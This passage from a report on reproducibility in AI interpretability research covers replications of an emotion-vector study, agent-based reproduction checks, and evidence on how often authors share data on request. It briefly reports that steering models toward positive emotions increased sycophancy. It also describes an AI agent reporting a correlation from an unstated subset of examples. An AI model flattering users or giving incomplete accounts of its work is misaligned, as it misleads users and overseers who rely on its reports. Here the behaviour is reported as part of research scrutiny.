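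This time the release includes activations and files for individual stories. If the files hold one averaged vector per story at the analysis layer, those for a 27B model take up about 3.8 GB. Researchers can use them to redraw the stories at random and recalculate everything, which they can't do with the 171 averages alone. Hollowell did this 1,000 times per model. For the base 27B model, the arousal correlation had a standard deviation of only 0.01 across the redraws, so it doesn't depend on a few stories. This test doesn't cover stories written by another model or a person.

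### Other attempts on the emotion study

Several other teams have repeated parts of the original study. Of eight recent papers Hollowell reviewed, only one follows the original extraction procedure, and none repeats the whole analysis.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, studied two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They found valence correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. Hollowell notes that they used nine stories per emotion, written by the model under study, for a total of 1,539. The valence result therefore doesn't seem to need 205,200 stories, or stories by Claude. (They compared their vectors with a different set of human ratings, so the correlations are not strictly comparable with the original's 0.81.)

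The arousal correlation again depended on the data. Hollowell reports that van der Ben and colleagues' highest arousal correlations were 0.17 to 0.21 with one set of stories and 0.41 to 0.45 with another. Without the original stories, nobody can tell how much of Claude's 0.66 correlation comes from the model and how much from the text.

In a separate study of three instruction-tuned models, Sun and colleagues found that no single direction captured arousal well, with a best correlation of 0.54, but they used only 27 emotions. When Hollowell reduced Gemma's set to 27, the arousal correlation usually fell in the same way, and Hollowell concludes that the size of the set explains the apparent failure to replicate. This is plausible, but Sun and colleagues also used other models and a different kind of text, so set size may not be the only cause. Running their models on all 171 emotions would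 test Hollowell's explanation.

*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* describes an attempt on Llama 3.1 8B, again with about 205,200 new stories. Generating them took about 16 hours on two Nvidia A30 GPUs. Replacing missing stories with similar ones therefore takes fairly little compute, but each team that generates its own adds another difference from the original.

*The Geometry of Yes* covers part of what Hollowell left out. It reports a clear valence direction in Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, and it also tests steering. Steering either model's activations towards positive emotions made it more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree with the user), as had happened with Claude. This supports the claim that the vectors affect behaviour, which comparisons with human ratings cannot do.

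### Automated checks of many studies

A replication like Hollowell's covers one paper. Two recent projects used AI agents (language models that can run code and work through multi-step tasks) to attempt many reproductions at once. The two projects' success rates measure different things.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system called MechEvalAgent to evaluate interpretability research. It takes a written report together with the code and data, and separate agents check three things:

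- whether the report, the plan and the code are consistent with one another;
- whether the code runs and a fresh attempt gives the reported results;
- whether the findings hold for a new model or new examples.

The agent that repeats the experiment can't see the report, so it can't copy the expected numbers. Another agent then compares the new results with the original ones using yes-or-no checks.

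Bai and colleagues tested the system on 30 pieces of research. Ten were repositories that people had written for papers. AI agents had produced the other 20, of which 10 tried to repeat established findings and 10 addressed open questions. More than 90% of the 30 had at least one reproducibility failure, and the checks of whether the code worked failed 60% of the time.

These figures are weak evidence of how many published findings are false. AI agents produced two thirds of the sample. The common problems were missing packages, trouble loading the model and arrays of the wrong shape. In the agents' projects, a later block of code often fixed the error. A project that failed one check also counts towards the 90%, the same as one whose code never ran.

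The scoring rule is also strict. Bai and colleagues ran every evaluation three times and counted a check as passed only if it passed all three times. If a single run wrongly fails a sound project 5% of the time, at least one of three independent runs will fail it about 14% of the time.

Human reviewers using the same checklists agreed with the system on more than 80% of judgments. The system found 67 of the 87 failures the reviewers found, and 51 that they missed. The three reviewers had co-written the paper, and each project had only one reviewer. When Bai and colleagues took away the system's ability to run code, or gave it only the report, its agreement with the reviewers fell to about 45% on average.

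One attempt failed to reproduce a correlation reported by an AI agent. The agent had repeated a study of how a language model predicts several tokens in a row, and it used the correlation to measure how well it had identified the responsible components. It reported 0.66, calculated on only a subset of the examples, but the new attempt gave 0.72 in all three evaluations. A list of the examples used would have explained the difference. Both attempts found overlapping sets of components, so the discrepancy doesn't refute the finding, and it concerns the agent's report rather than the published study.

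In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably their AI research system carries out experiments by having it reproduce 16 existing papers. The system, also called Mechanist, proposes and tests hypotheses about how AI models work, using a library of 32 analysis methods. Human experts and Claude Opus 5 judged the results. Mechanist did better than both Claude Code (a general programming agent) and an earlier automated research system.

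This test counts a failure against the agent, although the paper could also have left out a setting or reported a wrong result. The agent's score doesn't separate these causes, so it isn't possible to calculate a reproduction rate for interpretability papers from the 16 attempts. To get one, someone would have to investigate each failure and contact the authors where necessary.

### How often missing data was the cause

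The attempts above produced six notable mismatches or gaps. They are too few, and too closely related, to give a general rate.

| Mismatch or gap | Probable cause | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Valence correlation of 0.72 for Gemma, 0.81 for Claude | Chance is a sufficient explanation | The 45 values behind the original's plot |
| Gemma's arousal direction is unstable | The number of emotions and the layer | Claude's 171 vectors at several layers |
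| Weak arousal correlations in two small models | The choice of stories, at least in part | The original stories |
| No single arousal direction in three other models | Probably the smaller set of emotions | The same models with 171 emotions |
| No token-level cosine analysis for Gemma | Vector lengths not saved | Another run of the model |
| 0.66 in an agent's report, 0.72 on repetition | An unreported choice of examples | A list of the examples |

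Missing data or details directly caused the last two. In the first three, readers can't confidently identify the cause because data from the original work is unpublished. None of the six shows that a published claim was false.

That is weaker support for the original claims than it may seem. When the model, the stories and some of the settings all differ, those differences could nearly always explain a failed replication, so such attempts can seldom prove a claim wrong. Yen did withdraw two findings, but was checking their own earlier work with their own model, code and prompts.

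## How are requests for withheld activations made and answered?

A reader can ask the authors for the missing stories or for the 45 pairs of values behind one plot, either of which would help explain some of the mismatches between the emotion studies. In most fields where researchers have tested such requests, more fail than succeed. No published study appears to have measured how interpretability researchers respond, so the evidence comes from other sciences and other parts of computing.

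### How often authors send their data

Many papers describe their data as "available on reasonable request". Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, examined every article that 333 biomedical journals published in January 2019 and found that this was the most common kind of data sharing statement. They then requested the data for 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share it. They received replies for only 254 papers and data for about 7% of the 1,792. They also asked authors to consent to taking part in a study, which may have discouraged some.

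Other studies had more success. In *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines*, Tedersoo, Küngas and colleagues (2021) checked 875 papers in *Nature* and *Science* from nine disciplines and requested data for 310 whose main data weren't fully available. They received data for 39.4%, refusals for 19.4% and no answer for 41.3%, even after two reminders. Authors who had promised in the paper to share data on request did so in 42.3% of cases, compared with 38.3% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

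In *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, Stodden and colleagues (2018) tested a rule, introduced by *Science* in 2011, that requires authors to supply data and code on request. They sampled 204 computational papers. According to *Replicability or reproducibility?*, a later review, 24 of these already had their material online, and the team contacted the other 180 papers' authors. About a quarter never replied, and others asked for reasons, made promises they didn't keep or pointed back to the paper's supplement. The team obtained material for 36% of the 180. Including the papers with material already online, it had files for 44% of the sample and could reproduce the findings of 26%.

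The closest parallel to interpretability work on open models is an experiment on social scientists. In *Care to share?*, Krähmer, Schächtele and Schneck (2023) requested the analysis code for 1,206 papers from their authors. All the papers used the European Social Survey, which is public, so nobody could refuse on the grounds that the data were private. After up to three reminders and about six months, 37.5% of the authors they reached had supplied code. Another 28 had promised it but not delivered.

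Requests also take time. For *Requirements Quality Research Artifacts* (2024), a team tried to recover data and tools from software research. Authors took 24 days on average to answer and another 29 to deliver. In the first round, 13 of 35 authors delivered. The team then found that five of the artefacts belonged to people it had not contacted, and by the end 21 of 40 authors had delivered.

Results vary widely among smaller studies. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) reports obtaining 18 of 35 datasets that papers on educational data offered on request. *Handling Open Research Data within the Max Planck Society* (2024) reports about 20% for 84 papers. In the case study in *A framework for linking literature-based knowledge integration and infrastructure-supported knowledge integration* (2026), 30 authors didn't reply, and a request produced usable material for only one paper.

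Older data are harder to get. For *The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age* (2013), Vines, Albert and colleagues requested animal and plant measurements from 516 papers between 2 and 22 years old, and received 101 datasets. If their email address worked, researchers replied about old papers as readily as about new ones, but they had more often lost the older data or kept them on disks they could no longer read. Among researchers who reported what had happened to their data, the odds that the data still existed fell by 17% for each year of the paper's age. At that rate, a 90% chance that a dataset exists would fall to about 58% after ten years. Tedersoo and colleagues found that the data they could obtain on request declined more slowly, by about 6% a year.

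| Study | What the researchers requested | Share supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Gabelica and colleagues | Data from 1,792 biomedical papers | 7% |
| Vines and colleagues | Data from 516 biology papers | 20% |
| *Handling Open Research Data within the Max Planck Society* | Data from 84 papers | About 20% |
| Stodden and colleagues | Data and code from 180 papers in *Science* | 36% |
| Krähmer and colleagues | Code from 1,206 social-science papers | 37.5% of authors reached |
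| Tedersoo and colleagues | Data from 310 papers in *Nature* and *Science* | 39% |
| *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* | 35 educational datasets | 51% |
| *Requirements Quality Research Artifacts* | Research artefacts from 40 authors | 52.5% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. For example, Vines and colleagues counted papers with no working email address as failures, whereas Krähmer and colleagues left them out. Without those papers, Vines and colleagues' rate would be 26%. In most of these studies, requests also went only to authors who had not already published their data, so the rates are poor estimates for researchers in general.

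### What machine learning adds

The evidence on machine learning is more about reproducing results than requesting data. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to reproduce published methods with independently written code and counted a paper as reproducible if at least 75% of its claims held up. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a reproducibility programme at NeurIPS, puts the success rate of these attempts at 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't respond. It warns that authors may have been more willing to help if they knew their results would reproduce.

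In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) fully or partly reproduced 86% of the AI papers that shared code and data, but only 33% of those that shared data alone. Reproducibility suffered measurably when the data was poorly documented, but not when the code was. Careful researchers may be more likely to share code, so the gap can't all be attributed to the code itself. Still, the results suggest that an author with messy extraction code should send it as it is and spend the time describing the inputs.

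Activations differ from the data in the older studies in two ways that matter for a request. First, a large cache is expensive to keep. At an illustrative price of 20 dollars per terabyte per month, the 115 TB for one site in Gemma 2 9B would cost 2,300 dollars a month. A team therefore has good reason to delete the cache once the project ends, and caches may disappear faster than measurements of animals. Second, anyone with the model, the text and the settings can compute the activations again, which is impossible for measurements made on animals in 1991. If the model and text are available, a reader may do better to ask for a missing setting than for the cache.

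### Four ways to give access

Email is the simplest route, and it depends on one person reading the message and knowing where the files are.

Owners can put the activations in a gated repository, on a host that handles the requests. On Hugging Face, visitors to a gated repository must log in and agree to share their username and email address with the owner. The owner can approve everyone automatically or review each request, and can also ask about a visitor's purpose or employer. Automatic approval gives the owner a list of users without vetting them. Manual approval lets the owner vet people, but if the owner stops reading requests, new requesters can't get access. Neither option affects copies that people have already downloaded.

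A data-use agreement adds legal conditions. PhysioNet, an archive of medical data, requires people who want its restricted hospital records to complete training and sign an agreement not to identify patients or give others access. A similar agreement for activations should forbid users from reconstructing the text, because software such as SipIt can recover it from a complete cache. The agreement wouldn't make reconstruction harder, but it would give the authors grounds to act against anyone who did it.

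The fourth route is to leave the data in place and run the requester's code there. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) already works this way for open models that are too large for most researchers to run. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how it works:

1. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code that names a place in the model and says what to do there, such as reading a vector or changing it.
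2. NNsight, the accompanying software, converts the code into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the points where they attach to the model's own computation.
3. NDIF runs these operations on a copy of the model that is already loaded and that several users share.
4. The researcher gets back only the values that the code marks for saving.

The fourth step keeps downloads small. A reader could apply a probe to 1,000 sentences on the server and receive 4 KB of scores instead of 16 MB of vectors. The intervention graph is also a precise record of the experiment that another reader can store and rerun. NDIF can help only if it offers the exact model revision used in the paper and the reader has the text, so it doesn't give access to private prompts.

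Authors could adapt this design for a private cache. In the truth-probe example, a reader could send a script that fits a probe to random labels, and the authors would return a single accuracy score. This would complete the control task without releasing any activations.

The authors would need to limit what scripts can return, because scores along enough different directions would reveal the whole activation vector. Averages can also reveal a single vector, since a script could average over a group containing only one sentence. A sensible rule would allow only summary statistics for groups above a minimum size, and someone would have to read each script or cap the number of queries.

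### What to put in a request

A request should address the reasons authors give for refusing. When Tedersoo and colleagues asked 65 authors why they had declined, 29% said they had no time to look for the data, 28% said they had lost the data, and 23% gave privacy or legal reasons. In *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, a study of 130 surgical trials, 11 teams refused, five because they lacked ethics approval and three because they did not understand what the project was for.

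Formal archives ask applicants to cover most of these points in advance. Applicants to dbGaP, the US National Institutes of Health's archive of genetic data, must describe the planned research, list the datasets and collaborators, and name the person responsible for computer security. The table shows how such requirements would apply to the withheld caches from Schwarz's study of harmful requests. A reader might want to know why one method, whitened mean difference, blocked far fewer harmless requests than the original probe.

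| What to state | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The claim to be tested | Whether the formula alone explains the improvement | dbGaP asks for a research plan |
| The smallest subset needed | One Llama vector for each of the 3,008 reference requests and 140 matched requests, with labels but no text | dbGaP asks applicants to name the datasets |
| Storage and security | One encrypted disk, with no cloud copies | dbGaP asks for a person responsible for security |
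| Who will have access | Two named researchers | dbGaP asks for a list of collaborators |
| How long they will keep it | One year, then deletion | dbGaP approves access for a year at a time |
| What they will publish | Error counts, AUROC and code, but no vectors | PhysioNet asks users who publish results to share their code |

At four bytes per number, these vectors would take about 52 MB. The reader could fit the original probe's simpler formula to the same reference vectors and compare it with whitened mean difference on the matched requests, so that only the formula differed.

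A reader who first lists the files that are already public can ask for one missing file instead of "the data". Jia made a similar inventory before comparing language models with brain recordings, checking whether the brain recordings, word timings, model features and controls were all available for each collection. The study excluded one collection, NaturalStories, from the main evidence because that collection's neural files were incomplete.

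The wording of the email seems to matter less. Krähmer and colleagues varied it at random in their requests. Telling authors that they needn't tidy their code made no detectable difference, and neither did appeals to open-science principles, altruism or the prospect of a citation. Authors were more likely to share when the email presented the project as a response to the replication crisis than as a way to improve social science, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

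### What a useful reply contains

A statement that data are available on request is of little use if it doesn't specify who decides or how. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* lists the wordings in a sample of papers from 2009 to 2015. Most offered additional data "from the author" or invited "reasonable requests". A more specific one stated that the data would become available after three years, subject to a contract, and that the authors would examine each request. The study's team wrote to 38 authors, of whom 16 answered and six sent data.

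The criteria for granting access should be public before anyone applies. Otherwise authors can decide what counts as "reasonable" after seeing who is asking. For activations cached from private text, applicants might need a specific research question, secure storage and a signed agreement. Authors who want to finish their own analyses first should give an end date.

Requests should also have a deadline. Nature Portfolio's guidance for restricted data asks authors to state the reasons for the restriction, the conditions of access, a contact and how long a response will take. Tedersoo and colleagues treated 60 days as reasonable. Half of the authors who sent them data did so within 15 days, and only four sent it after the deadline.

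If the authors refuse, the reader can use their reason to decide what to try next. If the cache no longer exists, the reader can ask for the text and settings instead. If privacy is the obstacle, the authors may still be willing to run a script. Authors gave no specific reason in about 11% of the refusals that Tedersoo and colleagues recorded.

The contact for requests should be someone who will still be there in several years. PLOS, which publishes open-access journals, does not accept an author as the only contact for restricted data and asks for an institutional one, such as an ethics committee. This matters in interpretability, where a first author may be a student or on a short fellowship. A shared email address at a university or company partly solves the problem if someone has the job of reading the messages. That person also needs the password to the archive and enough documentation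 to find the right file.

### Who gets access

Some archives decide who can apply based on their job. The lead applicant to dbGaP must be a permanent employee of an institution, roughly at the level of a tenure-track professor or senior scientist. The archive can then hold an organisation responsible for any breach, but students and independent researchers can't be lead applicants. A rule that admits only "academics" would also exclude companies that publish interpretability research, such as Goodfire, and a university email address is poor evidence that an applicant can store data securely. It would be fairer to ask applicants to show that they can meet the conditions of access.

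Independent researchers can look for a university partner to sign the agreement and hold the data. They can also ask for something that doesn't require an agreement, such as a summary statistic or the output of a script. If the model and text are public, they can recompute the activations themselves.

Informal requests can also be handled unfairly. For *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours*, Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen (2023) posed as future PhD students and asked for the data behind 1,634 papers that offered it on request. Of those contacted, 54% replied and 14% shared data or said they would. Among authors who opened an email from a student at a US university, those who saw a Chinese name were 7 percentage points less likely to reply than those who saw an Anglo-Saxon one (95% confidence interval 1 to 13 points). Neither the university's prestige nor the student's gender affected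 the chance of a reply, and the planned tests of willingness to share were inconclusive. The difference in replies is moderate evidence of bias, since replying was not the outcome the team had registered in advance. A published procedure with a deadline would leave less room for such bias.

Authors have a conflict of interest when the person asking wants to test their result. Krähmer and colleagues cite earlier research that found a link between authors' willingness to share and the strength of their evidence, but they caution that differences between fields and topics could explain it. In their own experiment, mentioning the replication crisis raised the sharing rate, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the requests did not say that the sender doubted the particular paper, and one that did might get a different response.

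Asking the journal for help may not work. Savage and Vickers (2009) requested data from ten investigators whose journals required sharing (*Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*). Four refused, and none changed their answer when reminded of the rule. A more recent paper in *PLOS Medicine*, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told*, calls enforcement at most journals "weak" and monitoring "almost non-existent".

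A better safeguard is to have someone other than the authors decide. A university or repository could apply the published criteria and ask the authors only about technical matters, such as whether a file contains private text. A public list of requests, with the outcome and time taken for each, would also show whether critics get the same treatment as collaborators.

### What it costs authors

Authors have good reasons to hesitate to share activations. Someone has to find the files, check them for sensitive material and answer questions, and few employers reward this work. A large transfer can also cost money. At an illustrative price of five cents per gigabyte, sending the 115 TB cache once would cost $5,750.

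If the cache encodes private text, the authors may be liable if the recipient leaks it. They may also worry that someone will extract harmful requests, misread badly documented vectors or publish an analysis the authors had planned. Tedersoo and colleagues describe losing priority as a common concern among scientists.

Authors can avoid much of this work by preparing a small package before publication. For a probe study, it could contain the vectors for the test examples at the layer used in the paper, with an index and a short description of the settings. They could then answer most requests with a link or an agreement to sign, even after the full cache is gone. An author who can't share the vectors can instead offer to run one clearly defined script.

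### Closed models

Outsiders can obtain very little from inside a closed model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that commercial interfaces don't provide intermediate activations. Developers' research programmes have mostly made these interfaces cheaper to use. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, for example, have given researchers credits for the companies' models, which let them collect more text but not activations.

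The obstacle to sharing activations is only partly technical. A developer could accept intervention graphs from approved researchers and run them on its own machines, so the weights would never leave the company. It would have to control the outputs, because a large number of saved vectors could help someone imitate the model.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to having third-party evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Such an evaluator might be able to rerun a published analysis on the original model, which nobody outside can do. It isn't clear whether the evaluators will check interpretability papers or how much they will be free to publish. The pledges don't give ordinary readers a way to request activations.

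For now, readers have the best chance of getting data if they ask the authors for derived values that reveal little about the model. One example is the 45 pairs of numbers already shown in the paper's plot of Claude's valence scores, which would not reveal Claude's width.
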